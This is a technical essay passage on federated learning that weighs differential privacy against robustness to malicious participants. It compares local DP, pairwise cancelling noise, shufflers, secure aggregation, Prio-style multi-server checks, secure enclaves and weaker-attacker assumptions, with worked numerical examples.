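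The theorem for strongly convex losses assumes that no gradient is longer than C, but the gradient of such a loss grows without limit away from its minimum. The assumption can therefore hold only if training stays within a bounded region of parameter values, which ByzULDP does not enforce.

In March 2026, Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues removed this assumption in *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions*. Their method also combines clipping, robust aggregation and two kinds of momentum. They proved that it converges with high probability for smooth losses, convex or not, if the random errors in the gradients rarely take extreme values. But they use local DP for single records and assume that attackers can see other participants' updates. Privacy therefore adds the larger error that comes with an untrusted server, and this part of the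 error bound shrinks only with the square root of the number of honest participants.

In *Differentially Private Federated Learning with Byzantine-Robust Aggregation*, Nayak (2024) also assumed an honest-but-curious server, in a simulation meant to resemble fraud detection and clinical risk scoring. Twenty institutions, five of them malicious, trained on synthetic data for 60 rounds. The malicious ones reversed and doubled their updates. Each institution added noise before sending its update, and the server combined the updates with a trimmed mean.

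Adding the noise cut the trimmed mean's accuracy from 76.7% to 65.1%, below the roughly 70% that always guessing the common class would have scored. Its F1 score, which measures how well a model finds the rare class and has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.393 to 0.119.

The noise also protected much less than it appeared to. Nayak's formula gives a privacy budget of about ε = 9, but it assumes that each institution joins one round in 20 on average. All 20 institutions trained in every round, so standard accounting gives an ε of about 900. Although the noise was far too weak to protect anyone, it still undid most of the benefit of trimming when the institutions added it before the trimming.

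### What trust leaves unsolved

A trusted server does not reduce the robustness term, (f/n) · G². For the network in the experiment, with ε = 1 and a quarter of the 1,000 participants malicious, the lower bound's robustness term is 0.25 · G² and its privacy term is 0.53 · G², ignoring constants. With 10,000 participants, a quarter of them still malicious, the privacy term drops to 0.005 · G² and the robustness term stays at 0.25 · G². Once enough people take part, the differences between honest participants limit accuracy far more than privacy does.

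The privacy guarantee also requires that malicious participants cannot read the messages honest ones send to the server. If 250 attackers could copy one person's update, that person's data would affect 251 messages instead of one, and the noise would be far too small to hide it. Encrypted connections can prevent this.

The scheme does not hide the updates from the server, and secure aggregation cannot be used to hide them because trimming, like filtering, needs the individual values. Xiang and colleagues justify trusting the server by pointing to regulated fields such as health care and finance, where the law holds the server's operator accountable. The value of ε limits what outsiders can learn from the published models, but not what the operator, or anyone who breaks into the server, can learn from the updates.

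## What can partial trust achieve?

Under local DP, participants don't have to trust anyone, but the noise that protects honest participants also hides attackers. A trusted server removes most of this conflict between privacy and robustness, but it sees everybody's data. Several arrangements require an intermediate level of trust. In their conference slides *Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants*, Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2025) rate three of them as almost as accurate as a trusted server: a trusted shuffler that anonymises messages, cryptography that assumes attackers have limited computing power, and random numbers that pairs of participants share in secret.

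That rating measures the error from privacy. When some participants are malicious, robustness also depends on how much noise each message carries, because noise makes attacks harder to detect, and on whether anyone can still inspect individual messages. The arrangements differ more on these two points than on accuracy.

### Noise that cancels between pairs

Suppose Ann and Bob privately agree on a random number, say 50,000. Ann adds it to the income she reports and Bob subtracts it from his. The total stays correct even though both reports are wrong. In CafCor, the algorithm that Allouah and colleagues built on this idea, every pair of participants adds and subtracts a shared random number in this way for every parameter in every round. Each pair only has to agree on one random seed before training starts, because two devices that run the same generator from the same seed produce the same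 numbers. Each participant also adds some independent noise that does not cancel. Without it, the server could add up the messages and learn the exact total.

In the income example, with 1,000 people, a cap of 200,000 dollars and ε = 0.5, each pair's shared noise and each person's independent noise can have a standard deviation of about 87,000 dollars. The total noise in one report has a standard deviation of about 2.7 million dollars, more than the 1.9 million under local DP, so the report reveals very little. The shared noise cancels in the average, leaving an error of about 2,700 dollars, compared with 1,900 for a trusted server and 61,000 for local DP.

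Allouah and colleagues call this guarantee secret-based local differential privacy. An algorithm satisfies it if the record of all messages is (ε, δ)-differentially private even when the server knows a specified subset of the secrets. Neighbouring datasets can differ in all of one participant's data, so the protection is user-level. If the server knows all the secrets, the definition becomes ordinary local DP. The most important case for the trilemma is when every malicious participant gives its seeds to the server while pairs of honest participants keep theirs secret.

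Malicious participants also reduce accuracy, because they need not subtract the noise they share with honest ones. With f of them, each honest message keeps f leftover pieces of shared noise as well as its independent piece. The squared error from noise therefore grows in proportion to f + 1. When f is clearly below half of n and the loss is strongly convex, the guaranteed excess loss after many rounds is of the order

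(f + 1)d/(n²ε²) + f/(nε²) + (f/n)G².

With 100 participants, five of them malicious, the first term is six times the error with a trusted server and about a seventeenth of the error under local DP. With five malicious participants among 10,000, it is still six times the trusted server's error and about 1,700 times smaller than the local one. But if attackers make up a fixed 10% of participants, the first term stays at about a tenth of the local error no matter how many people join, so the improvement over local DP is only a constant factor. Constants reduce this gain further. In the income example with 100 malicious people, the leftover noise would cause an error of about 31,000 dollars in the average income of the honest people, even if the server knew whom to ignore. Local DP with the same 900 honest people would be off by 65,000 dollars.

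The second term, f/(nε²), equals the interaction term in the 2023 theorem. Shared secrets do not reduce it in this bound, because each message still carries as much noise as under local DP. For the system of 100 million phones, 0.1% of them malicious, the error due to privacy alone falls from 0.0043 to about 0.000004 under CafCor's formula, while the interaction term stays at 0.001.

No phone could run CafCor with a million participants. Exchanging the seeds takes little work, but each participant must generate one noise vector per partner in every round. With 100 participants and the network of 431,080 parameters, that is 43 million random numbers each, which takes well under a second. With a million participants, each phone would have to generate 431 billion. In 2022, César Sabater and colleagues proposed pairing each participant with only a few others, but they gave no accuracy guarantee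 against malicious participants.

Privacy now depends on keeping the seeds secret from the server. If the server learned all of one person's seeds in the income example, only the 87,000 dollars of independent noise would protect that person, and ε would rise from 0.5 to about 14. A server that ran the directory of public keys could learn the seeds by substituting its own keys for the participants', so somebody else has to run the directory. A phone that loses its connection affects accuracy instead, because it leaves its partners' noise uncancelled, just as an attacker would, so f has to include the phones that fail.

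One of the paper's refinements is risky because it makes privacy depend on an attacker misbehaving. Allouah and colleagues point out that participants can leave out the independent noise if at least one malicious participant keeps its seeds from the server, since the noise shared with that attacker stays in the total and serves the same purpose. But this works only if the attacker doesn't subtract its share. If the attacker follows the protocol, all the noise cancels and the server can read the exact total.

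### What the CafCor experiments found

Allouah and colleagues trained the 431,080-parameter network for 30 rounds with 100 participants, of whom either five or ten were malicious and used the A Little Is Enough attack. All honest participants drew their data from the same distribution, which is the easiest case for a robust rule.

With five attackers who did not collude with the server, CafCor matched the accuracy of central DP without attackers, at 83% on digits and 72% on clothing. When all five gave their seeds to the server, accuracy fell by 8% on digits but hardly changed on clothing. With ten attackers, CafCor did slightly worse than central DP if they kept their seeds and noticeably worse if they shared them, especially on digits, but it still did far better than local DP. The paper presents the runs without collusion as evidence for leaving out the independent noise, so the runs with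 collusion are safer to rely on.

The privacy guarantees were weak, with budgets of ε = 26.4 and 27.8 on digits and 39.6 on clothing, all at δ = 0.0001. An ε of 26.4 allows one participant's data to make an outcome up to about 290 billion times as likely. CafCor's privacy theorem requires ε to be below ln(1/δ), about 9.2 here, so the researchers computed these budgets numerically.

The error formula explains why the experiments needed such large privacy budgets. For 100 participants, including five attackers, its first term at ε = 1 is 259 times the squared clipping length. In the same units, a server that always answers zero has an error of at most 1. At ε = 27.8 the term is 0.33, compared with 0.06 for a trusted server and 5.6 for local DP. The formula depends on the number of participants and ε only through their product, so 2,800 participants, including five attackers, would get the same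 0.33 at ε = 1. CafCor might therefore work with a meaningful privacy guarantee in a system of a few thousand participants, but nobody has shown this experimentally.

### Rényi DP is a way of accounting

In their position paper, Allouah and colleagues list Rényi DP, along with shuffling and shared secrets, as a way to relax the problem. They wrongly claim that its bounds, for a fixed order α, "do not directly map to DP" because they limit the average risk and not the worst case.

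The Rényi divergence of order α > 1 between two output distributions P and Q is

D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) · ln E_{z∼Q}[(P(z)/Q(z))^α].

A procedure satisfies (α, r)-Rényi DP if this divergence is at most r for every pair of neighbouring datasets. The formula does average over outputs, but the power α gives extra weight to those where the likelihood ratio is large. Any such guarantee also implies an ordinary one. For every δ between 0 and 1, the procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private with

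ε = r + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1).

Xia and colleagues rely on this conversion for their compressed training, and Allouah and colleagues use it in their own privacy proof for CafCor.

If a model trains for 100 rounds, each with enough Gaussian noise for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, the textbook rule sets the noise at about 48.5 times the sensitivity. Gaussian noise of z times the sensitivity satisfies Rényi DP with r = α/(2z²), which is 0.0051 at α = 24. Rényi budgets of the same order add up, so the total for 100 rounds is 0.51. Converting this to ε at δ = 0.00001 adds ln(100,000)/23, or 0.50, which gives ε = 1.0. For the same rounds, simple addition gave 10 and the sharper theorem gave 5.9. A badly chosen order gives a larger ε (at α = 2 the conversion would add 11.5), so accounting software tries many orders and keeps the best result.

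Rényi DP lets designers add less noise for the same final ε without requiring additional trust. It doesn't change who sees the messages or what attackers may do, so it doesn't weaken the threat model.

By the same arithmetic, CafCor's budget of ε = 27.8 at δ = 0.0001 corresponds, for Gaussian noise, to two distributions about 4.3 standard deviations apart. In the worst case, a server that knew a participant held one of two datasets could tell which one with about 98% accuracy, or more than 99% for the clothing runs.

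### Shuffling

A system can hide who sent a message instead of hiding what it contains. *Augmented Shuffle Protocols for Accurate and Robust Frequency Estimation under Differential Privacy* (2025) describes the basic protocol. Each participant randomises their answer, encrypts it with the data collector's public key and sends it to a separate party, the shuffler. The shuffler, which cannot read the messages, removes the senders' names and passes them on in random order. The collector can read the messages but does not know who sent each one, as long as it does not collude with the shuffler.

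Suppose a million people take part in the coin survey about cheating in exams, and the collector already knows everyone's true answer except yours. The collector would see your randomised answer if names were attached, but after shuffling it sees only the number of yeses. Other people's coins make that number vary by about 430, while your true answer shifts its expected value by 0.5.

A theorem in *Fully Oblivious Differential Privacy for Frequency Estimation in the Augmented Shuffle Model* (2026) puts a figure on this effect. If each participant's message satisfies local DP with budget ε₀, the shuffled messages satisfy (ε, δ)-DP with

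ε = ln(1 + 4(e^ε₀ − 1)√(2 ln(4/δ)) / √((e^ε₀ + 1)n) + 4/n).

For the coin survey, ε₀ is 1.1 and ε is 0.023 at δ = 0.0000001, about 47 times smaller. The formula applies only if ε₀ is at most ln(n/(8 ln(2/δ)) − 1). With 100 participants and δ = 0.0001, no positive ε₀ meets that condition, so the formula would not help a consortium of 100 hospitals.

Designers can also keep ε fixed and reduce the noise in each message, which helps against attackers too. In the earlier survey of a million people with ε = 0.1, a shuffler would allow ε₀ = 3.1, so phones could report truthfully about 96% of the time instead of 52.5%. The surveyor would then multiply the average report by 1.09 instead of 20, and the 10,000 liars would shift the result by 0.55 percentage points instead of ten. That is almost the same shift as if they had lied only about their opinions and let their phones randomize the answers as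 designed. CafCor's shared noise doesn't limit attackers in this way, because each message stays as noisy as before.

Whole model updates gain less. Once ε₀ is above 1, the best achievable squared error for d numbers falls only as d/(nε₀), and the condition on ε₀ lets ε₀ grow only with the logarithm of n. For a single average over a million phones at ε = 1, each phone could use ε₀ = 8.6. Compared with local DP, this would make the error about nine times smaller, while a trusted server would make it a million times smaller.

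Shuffling works better for training because training spreads the privacy budget over many rounds. When the budget per round is on the order of 1/√n or less, shuffling comes within logarithmic factors of a trusted server. A million phones that train for several hundred rounds with a total ε of 1 meet this condition.

Other protocols have each participant send several messages, and these match the accuracy of a trusted server for counts and sums at ordinary privacy budgets. To use them for a model update, however, participants would have to send its d numbers separately, and the shuffler would mix everyone's numbers together. The server could not reassemble anyone's update, so a filter such as CAF would have no individual updates to inspect.

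If the shuffler and the collector collude, participants are protected only by their own randomisation. In the survey, that protection is ε₀ = 3.1, so the collector would know each person's answer with about 96% confidence. Some multi-message protocols give no local protection, so collusion would expose everything.

### Malicious senders behind a shuffler

Shuffling relies on other people's noise, so its privacy guarantee can weaken when some of them don't add any. *Connecting Robust Shuffle Privacy and Pan-Privacy* (2020) defines a protocol as robustly private if its guarantee holds whenever at least a fraction γ of participants follow it. The worst malicious participants can do to privacy is drop out, because any messages they add cannot reveal more about the honest ones. Many published protocols meet this definition without changes, according to *Lemmas of Differential Privacy* (2022),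 but some do not.

Single-message protocols lose protection gradually as more participants collude with the collector. *Augmented Shuffle Differential Privacy Protocols for Large-Domain Categorical and Key-Value Data* (2025) explains that n in the formula drops to the number of participants who don't collude. In the survey, collusion with half a million people would raise ε from 0.1 to about 0.14. The paper's own protocols avoid this loss by having the shuffler add the noise, but participants must then trust the shuffler to do more than mix messages.

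Accuracy is a bigger problem, because anonymity also protects attackers. *Defense against Poisoning Attacks under Shuffle-DP* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies protocols in which honest participants sometimes send extra messages as noise. One of these protocols counts yes-or-no answers as accurately as a trusted server when everyone is honest, but a single attacker can send on the order of n false messages undetected. If everyone must send a fixed number of messages, the collector can detect the attack by counting them, but it still cannot tell which ones to discard.

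Their defence arranges the participants in a binary tree, with one person at each leaf. Every node runs the protocol separately on the people below it. The collector compares each node's total with the sum of its two children's totals. If they differ too much, it uses the children's totals instead of the node's. This works for any statistic whose value for two groups combined is the sum of their separate values, such as a count, sum or frequency table. With no attackers, the error is of the same order as in the original protocol.

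One attacker raises the error for counts from a constant to the order of (log n)³, and k attackers raise it k times as much. For a million people, (log n)³ is about 2,600 with natural logarithms, so, ignoring constants, around 380 attackers would make the guaranteed error as large as the whole population. This defence is therefore for systems with very few attackers.

In the survey example, 10,000 attackers did little damage because each could send only one message. Wang and colleagues consider it unrealistic for a shuffler to check senders' identities. This is a fair objection to anonymous relay networks, but a company that shuffles messages from phones with registered accounts could enforce that limit. An earlier protocol for frequency tables instead uses blind signatures, which let an authority approve a message without seeing it. Whichever method a system uses, the server can't ban a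 repeat offender in later rounds unless someone keeps track of identities.

### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation uses the same cancelling trick as CafCor to hide messages completely. Keith Bonawitz and colleagues at Google published the standard protocol in 2017. In each pair of participants, one adds a mask to its message and the other subtracts the same mask. The masks are so large that each message looks like random digits, but they cancel in the sum, which is all the server learns. Participants also give each other fragments of their secrets, so that those who remain can remove the masks of anyone who drops out. The protocol is efficient enough to run on phones, and Google uses it to train its keyboard.

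Participants must still add noise to protect the result, as with homomorphic encryption, but they can divide it among themselves. In the income example, each person adds noise of about 61,000 dollars instead of 1.9 million, and the average is off by 1,900 dollars, the same as with a trusted server. If 10% of participants might withhold their noise, the others can add about 5% more to compensate.

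This arrangement fails at robust aggregation because trimming and filtering need the individual updates. If one person reports ten billion dollars, anyone who sees the total can tell that something is wrong but not who is responsible. A careful liar can choose a false report that keeps the total plausible.

As a partial remedy, participants can prove that their updates are no longer than the clipping length without revealing the updates. Malicious participants can then shift the average by at most 2η times that length. In the income example, 100 liars who all report the cap of 200,000 dollars raise the average from 40,000 to 56,000. They do more damage than they could under trimming, but the surveyor does not have to magnify the reports, so the damage does not grow as ε shrinks. That matters in training, where the privacy budget per round is small. Allouah and colleagues mention a 2023 system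 that combines such proofs with secure aggregation, but object that the proofs take a lot of computation.

Alternatively, the server can run secure aggregation within small groups and apply a robust rule to the group averages. Suppose there are 1,000 participants in 100 groups of ten. If 1% are malicious, about ten groups will contain an attacker, and a trimmed mean can still work. If 10% are malicious, about 65 groups will contain one, and no robust rule can help. Smaller groups tolerate more attackers but hide each person among fewer others.

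### Two or more servers that do not collude

The proofs take much less computation if several servers check them together. In *Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017), each participant splits a number into random shares, one for each server. Suppose that two servers count yes answers and do all arithmetic modulo 101. A phone with a yes (1) sends 58 to one server and 44 to the other, since 58 + 44 = 102, which is 1 modulo 101. A second phone splits its yes into 90 and 12, and a third splits its no (0) into 17 and 84. The servers' totals are 165 and 140, or 64 and 39 modulo 101. These add up to 103, which is 2 modulo 101, the number of yes answers. Each server has seen only random numbers, so neither can learn anyone's answer without the other.

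A malicious phone could send 30 to one server and 20 to the other, which would add 50 to the count without either server detecting it. Prio therefore has each phone prove that its number x is valid, which for a yes-or-no answer means that x(x − 1) = 0. For 50, the product is 26 modulo 101, so the servers should reject it.

Each server can add shares on its own, but multiplying them would require a lot of communication between servers, so the phone does that work in advance. It encodes the inputs of all M multiplications in the check as two polynomials, f and g, and their results as a third, h = f·g, and sends shares of these. The servers then test whether f·g = h at a random point. If the phone cheated, the two sides are different polynomials of degree at most 2M, so they agree at no more than 2M points. With 434 multiplications and 64-bit numbers, cheating succeeds less than once in 10¹⁶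 attempts.

In tests with five servers around the world, Prio was 5.7 times slower than collecting the data with no privacy, while a system with older zero-knowledge proofs was 267 times slower. For a survey of 434 true-or-false questions, each submission took 26 milliseconds of computation on a phone and under 2 milliseconds on the servers.

Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh concluded that a system can have strong privacy, robustness and speed at the same time, but they use "robust" in a narrower sense than the trilemma does. Malicious participants must be unable to affect the result except by misreporting their own values. For example, a car cannot report a speed of 100,000 kilometres an hour, but it can report 200 while parked. This robustness also requires all the servers to be honest, whereas privacy requires only one honest server. The published sum has no differential privacy unless the servers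 add noise.

Even so, splitting the work between servers removes the interaction between privacy and robustness. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh describe randomised response as robust because each phone can change the raw count by at most 1. This ignores the correction for false answers, which multiplies that change by 50 if phones give the false answer 49% of the time. In Prio, a liar can change the result by no more than one honest person could. If each of two servers adds enough noise for differential privacy on its own, participants are protected even when the other server is dishonest. This doubles the variance of the noise, so the average income is off by about 2,700 dollars instead of 1,900.

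The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is turning Prio into a standard. *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026) specifies a protocol with exactly two servers. An earlier revision of the draft replaced the word "robustness" with "verifiability", which describes the property better. The draft's example is a survey of people's heights that accepts values from 80 to 250 centimetres. An attacker cannot claim to be 400 centimetres tall but can send many false reports of 250.

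Fake participants can also threaten privacy. If 999 of the 1,000 reports in a batch come from the party that wants the result, it can subtract them from the total and learn the remaining one. Geoghegan and colleagues suggest authenticating participants and adding differential privacy, but their protocol requires neither. They also warn against storing both servers' data with the same cloud company, which could then recombine the shares.

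The protocol was still a draft in October 2026. It depends on the Internet Research Task Force's *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions*, a companion specification that covers counts, sums, histograms and sums of vectors. The specification went to a vote of the research steering group the same month. Firefox has already tried the approach. According to Mozilla's *Built for Privacy* (2023), Mozilla chose the nonprofit behind Divvi Up, a private measurement service, to run one of the servers.

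In model training, summing vectors and checking their norms amounts to federated averaging with enforced clipping. It does not implement a trimmed mean or a filter, because those compare participants' updates with one another. In Prio's original design, the proof grows with the number of multiplications, so proving that an update of d numbers is within the norm limit adds about 2d numbers to what the participant sends. The standardised version shortens the proof by checking the multiplications in batches.

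### When a server cheats

Servers can go further and run the entire training on shares, a technique called secure multi-party computation. They could then apply any robust rule, but comparisons are as difficult on shares as on encrypted numbers. To save computation and communication, many of these systems protect only against passive servers, which follow the protocol and only look at what they receive. The usual justification is that an established company would not risk its reputation by cheating.

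That argument assumes that somebody would notice. *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC* (Jagielski, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) showed that a server can cheat with almost no risk of being caught. When the servers multiply two hidden numbers x and y, a dishonest server can change the result to xy + e for any e it chooses, without knowing x or y. The last step of softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities, is a multiplication, so the server can add any error it chooses to the probabilities. The gradient depends on the difference between these probabilities and the correct label, so the server can push training in a direction of its choice.

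Jagielski and colleagues used such errors to shift, scale and erase gradients. They used these operations to build attacks that corrupt a model without an obvious loss of accuracy and others that reconstruct exact training examples. They tested the attacks by simulating the errors in unprotected training rather than on a running multi-party system. Protocols that check the servers' work would stop these attacks but are less efficient.

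Prio's protection is stronger in that a dishonest server still learns nothing about individuals if the other server is honest. The dishonest server can, however, change the published total by any amount. Neither design protects anyone if all the servers collude.

### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a sealed area whose memory the chip encrypts so that the machine's owner cannot read it. The chip also signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program. Participants' devices can check this statement and send their updates only to a program that independent experts have examined. Inside the enclave, the program can run a robust filter on the raw updates, add a small amount of noise and release only the noisy result. Google and Meta have both built federated systems that use enclaves for aggregation.

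Of these arrangements, only enclaves combine a trusted server's accuracy with full inspection of updates and close to ordinary speed. However, participants must trust the chip maker and the machine's physical security. Attacks published in autumn 2025, including Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, used cheap devices placed between a processor and its memory. Some extracted the keys that sign attestations, so an attacker could make an unprotected program appear to be running in an enclave.

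Chip makers generally exclude physical attacks from their enclaves' threat models. In federated learning, though, the server's operator has physical access to the machine and is the party that participants are trying not to trust. Enclaves therefore protect better against outside hackers and curious employees than against the company that operates the server.

Software can also leak data, because the order in which a program reads its memory may reveal something about the data even if the contents stay encrypted. Oblivious algorithms avoid this by reading memory in the same pattern whatever the data, but they take more computation. If an attack on an enclave succeeds, it exposes every raw update, so participants lose as much privacy as if they had trusted a dishonest server.

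The table below compares the arrangements. The error column gives the order of the squared error that privacy adds to one average of d parameters, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Differences between honest participants add further error in every row.

| Arrangement | Whom participants trust | Error from privacy | Cost | If the trust is misplaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local DP | Nobody | d/(nε²) | Noise hides attackers and ruins large models | Does not apply |
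| Shared secrets (CafCor) | Other honest participants, and whoever runs the key directory | (f + 1)d/(n²ε²) + f/(nε²) | One noise vector per partner in every round; dropouts count as attackers | Only the small independent noise remains |
| Shuffler, one message each | A shuffler that does not collude with the collector | About d/(n²ε²) if ε per round is of order 1/√n or less, otherwise closer to local DP | Needs many participants and a limit on messages | The weaker local guarantee remains |
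| Secure aggregation with divided noise | Enough honest participants, and whoever runs the key directory | d/(n²ε²) | No robust rule can inspect updates; length proofs take computation | The server may read individual updates |
| Two servers (Prio) | One honest server for privacy, both for a correct result | d/(n²ε²), doubled | Checks that inputs are valid but not that they are true | One dishonest server can falsify the result; two can read everything |
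| Secure hardware | The chip maker and whoever can touch the machine | d/(n²ε²) | Special processors and independent checks of the code | The attacker reads every update |
| Trusted server | The server's operator | d/(n²ε²) | Very little | The operator or an intruder reads every update |

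## Does assuming a weaker attacker help?

Designs that use a shuffler, a second server or a secure chip require participants to trust that component. Designers can instead keep local DP, so that nobody else sees a participant's raw data, and assume that malicious participants are weaker. The assumptions can concern what attackers can do, how many there are, when they are active, or what the server knows about honest data.

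### Lying about data but not about noise

If malicious participants can lie about their data but can't tamper with the software that adds noise, they do much less damage. In the survey of a million people at ε = 0.1, the error that 10,000 of them can cause falls from ten percentage points to half a point. The surveyor still multiplies every report by 20, but the noise each phone adds has already reduced the average effect of a lie by the same factor, so the two cancel.

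Li, Berrett and Yu (2022), in *On robustness and local differential privacy*, studied data that somebody has corrupted before the noise goes on. In their model, each record comes from the honest population with probability 1 − η and from anywhere at all otherwise. They estimated the average of a single number whose p-th central moment is at most 1, where a larger p means fewer extreme values. Up to constants, the best achievable squared error is the larger of

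(nε²)^(−(1−1/p)) and η^(2−2/p).

The first term comes from privacy and the second from corruption, and neither depends on the other's parameter. With a million people, ε = 0.1, η = 0.01 and p = 2, both terms are 0.01. Halving ε doubles the privacy term to 0.02 and doesn't change the corruption term. The corruption term can't be avoided, because if corruption makes two populations produce identical raw data, adding noise afterwards can't make them distinguishable.

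Li and colleagues found the same separation for estimating a median and the shape of a distribution, and a slightly different form of it for choosing between two hypotheses. They found no problem in which privacy ruled out robustness. Some private methods, including a test based on randomised response, withstood corruption without any change. Others had to be modified, such as averaging with standard noise when the true average could lie anywhere in a wide range.

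With clipped gradients, each malicious participant can only replace one vector within the clipping length with another, so together they move the average by at most 2η times that length. The noise averages out as usual. The attackers add squared error of order η², compared with η²/ε² when they can send anything. These errors are similar at ε = 1. At ε = 0.1, a plausible budget for one round of training, attackers who add their noise honestly contribute about 100 times less squared error, and the server can use a plain average.

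The order of events is what matters, as Chhor and Sentenac (2022), in *Robust Estimation of Discrete Distributions under Local Differential Privacy*, showed by putting the corruption after the noise. They imagined n hospitals with m patients each, where every patient's diagnosis is one of K and is randomised with budget ε. A fraction η of the hospitals then send whatever they like. The attackers' contribution to the error, summed over all diagnoses, is

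(η/ε) · √(K/m),

which is √K/ε times larger than without privacy. With 100 diagnoses and ε = 0.5, that is a factor of 20. In effect, privacy shrinks each hospital's m patients to mε²/K, so 10,000 patients are worth 25. The best way to randomise doesn't depend on η, so honest hospitals can use the same software whether or not they expect attackers. The analysis does have to change, because the usual private estimator is no longer robust.

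Real training protocols have the same weakness. Wang, Tong and colleagues (2025) attacked three of them in *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy*, using malicious participants who either add the required noise or skip it. In one protocol, each participant randomly rounds every parameter to one of two values, c ± r(e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1), where c is the middle of the allowed range and r is half its width. At ε = 0.1, those values lie about 20r from the middle. An honest participant with the largest allowed parameter sends the upper value only 52.5% of the time, but an attacker can send it every time without any single message looking wrong. Wang and colleagues also designed attacks that got past the defenses trimmed means and Multi-Krum and did substantial damage. If the model fails, participants who have used up their privacy budgets can't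 simply retrain it.

### Making participants prove that they added noise

Assuming that attackers add noise honestly is only as safe as whatever stops them from modifying their software. Cryptographic protocols can enforce honest noise. In 2004, Andris Ambainis, Markus Jakobsson and Helger Lipmaa published such protocols for randomised response, and in 2021 Fumiyuki Kato, Yang Cao and Masatoshi Yoshikawa used them to build verifiable versions of local DP surveys.

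For ε = 0.1, a participant prepares 21 encrypted messages, 11 with the true answer and 10 with the opposite one. The encryption lets the surveyor open only one, chosen at random, and hides from the participant which one it was. The participant also proves that the messages are split 11 to 10 without revealing which answer is in the majority. A dishonest participant can still put the false answer in the majority, but this has the same effect as lying about their opinion and then adding the noise correctly.

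Stricter privacy needs a bigger deck because the split has to be closer to even. The smallest deck that allows this has about 2/ε cards, or about 200 for ε = 0.01. With verification, part of the conflict between privacy and robustness therefore results in more computation instead of more error.

The amount of data each participant must send depends heavily on the protocol. If a participant sent one verified bit for each of 431,080 parameters, with ε = 0.1 for each bit, it would need 9 million cards a round. At 64 bytes per card, that is about 0.6 gigabytes before counting the proofs, compared with 1.7 megabytes for the unprotected update, and would take 10 minutes to upload at 1 megabyte per second. The total privacy loss across all the bits would also be far above 0.1. A protocol in which each participant sends a single noisy bit about the whole update needs only one deck. For ε up to about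 1, the best one-bit protocols lose little accuracy compared with longer messages. Verified noise looks practical for surveys and possible for training, but I know of no large training run that has used it.

### How many attackers are realistic?

Most attack papers assume that a fifth to a half of the participants are malicious. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, pointed out that controlling a quarter of the roughly one billion installations of Google's keyboard would mean compromising 250 million phones. They argued that in a large phone system, attackers who only corrupt data could realistically control at most 0.1% of the devices, and attackers who break into the software and send arbitrary updates at most 0.01%.

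Their argument is mainly about cost. At about 25 dollars each, buying 100,000 phones, or 0.01% of a billion, would cost an attacker 2.5 million dollars. The attacker would then have to break into them, avoid detection and keep up with frequent software changes. Someone with that much access could make more money by stealing passwords or committing advertising fraud. An insider at the app's developer could reach more devices, but would probably control the server too, which is outside the usual threat model.

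They then tested attacks at these rates on a server that uses a plain average:

| Task | No attack | 0.1% corrupt their data | 0.01% send arbitrary updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Colour photographs | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues describe the plain average as highly robust on this evidence. That description fits the middle column better than the last, where one malicious device in 10,000 reduces accuracy by up to ten percentage points. Their case for simple defences is stronger. With existing robust rules, accuracy fell by less than one point in most settings, even when 1% of participants were malicious. Norm bounding, which shortens any update longer than a fixed limit, protected about as well as the more elaborate rules.

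But norm bounding loses most of its value under local DP, and these experiments did not add the noise that local DP requires. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the noise on each parameter has a standard deviation of about 9.7 times the clipping length. With 431,080 parameters, a typical honest message is about 6,400 times the clipping length, so the norm bound must allow messages that long. An attacker can send a vector of the same length that points entirely in a harmful direction. If 0.01% of participants do this, they move the plain average by 0.64 clipping lengths, as much as if 32% of participants had lied about their data but added noise honestly.

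The cost argument also depends on the operator keeping out fake accounts, as Shejwalkar and colleagues assume. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) compares the cost of adding fake participants with that of compromising real devices, in a system with 3,400 real participants and norm bounding. Making 5% of participants malicious cost 179 dollars using fake participants and reduced accuracy by 1.4 points. Reaching the same share by compromising real devices cost 17,000 dollars and reduced accuracy by 3.0 points. Adding 1,458 fake participants, 30% of the total, cost 1,458 dollars and reduced accuracy by 17 points.

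None of this helps a small consortium, where one malicious hospital out of 20 is already 5% of the participants. For such groups, Shejwalkar and colleagues rely on contracts and professionally maintained software to prevent arbitrary updates. They found that corrupted data did no damage in this setting, even when updates were combined by plain averaging.

### Attackers who are present only in some rounds

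Attack papers often assume that attackers take part in every round, but a server that picks phones at random doesn't guarantee this. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a server that picks 10 of 100 participants each round. An attacker would need to control about 70 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of getting at least four malicious participants into a given round.

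They re-ran published attacks on images, text and tables under more practical conditions. Attacks that had looked consistently strong became unstable, with results that depended on the dataset, and several stopped working or visibly reduced the model's ordinary performance. This broadly supports the findings of Shejwalkar and colleagues, who had tested only attacks that reduce overall accuracy.

One of their calculations, though, holds only for a single malicious participant. They put the chance of an attack that lasts five rounds at 0.1⁵, or 0.001%, which is the chance that the server picks one particular participant five times in a row. If 10 of the 100 participants are malicious, each round has a 67% chance of including at least one of them, and the chance that this happens five rounds in a row is 13%.

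Random selection can also work in the attackers' favour. In the same system, attackers make up at least half of the ten chosen phones in about one round in 1,500, and no robust rule can protect that round. This is much rarer in larger rounds. Random selection also leaves the server with no history in which to spot consistent misbehaviour by phones that take part only once or twice.

Some researchers drop a different assumption, that attackers cooperate. In *XFED* (2026), each compromised device computes its own malicious update without contacting the others, as silent malware might. The researchers consider such malware a more realistic way to control a significant share of participants than fake accounts, so they limit the attackers' coordination but not their number.

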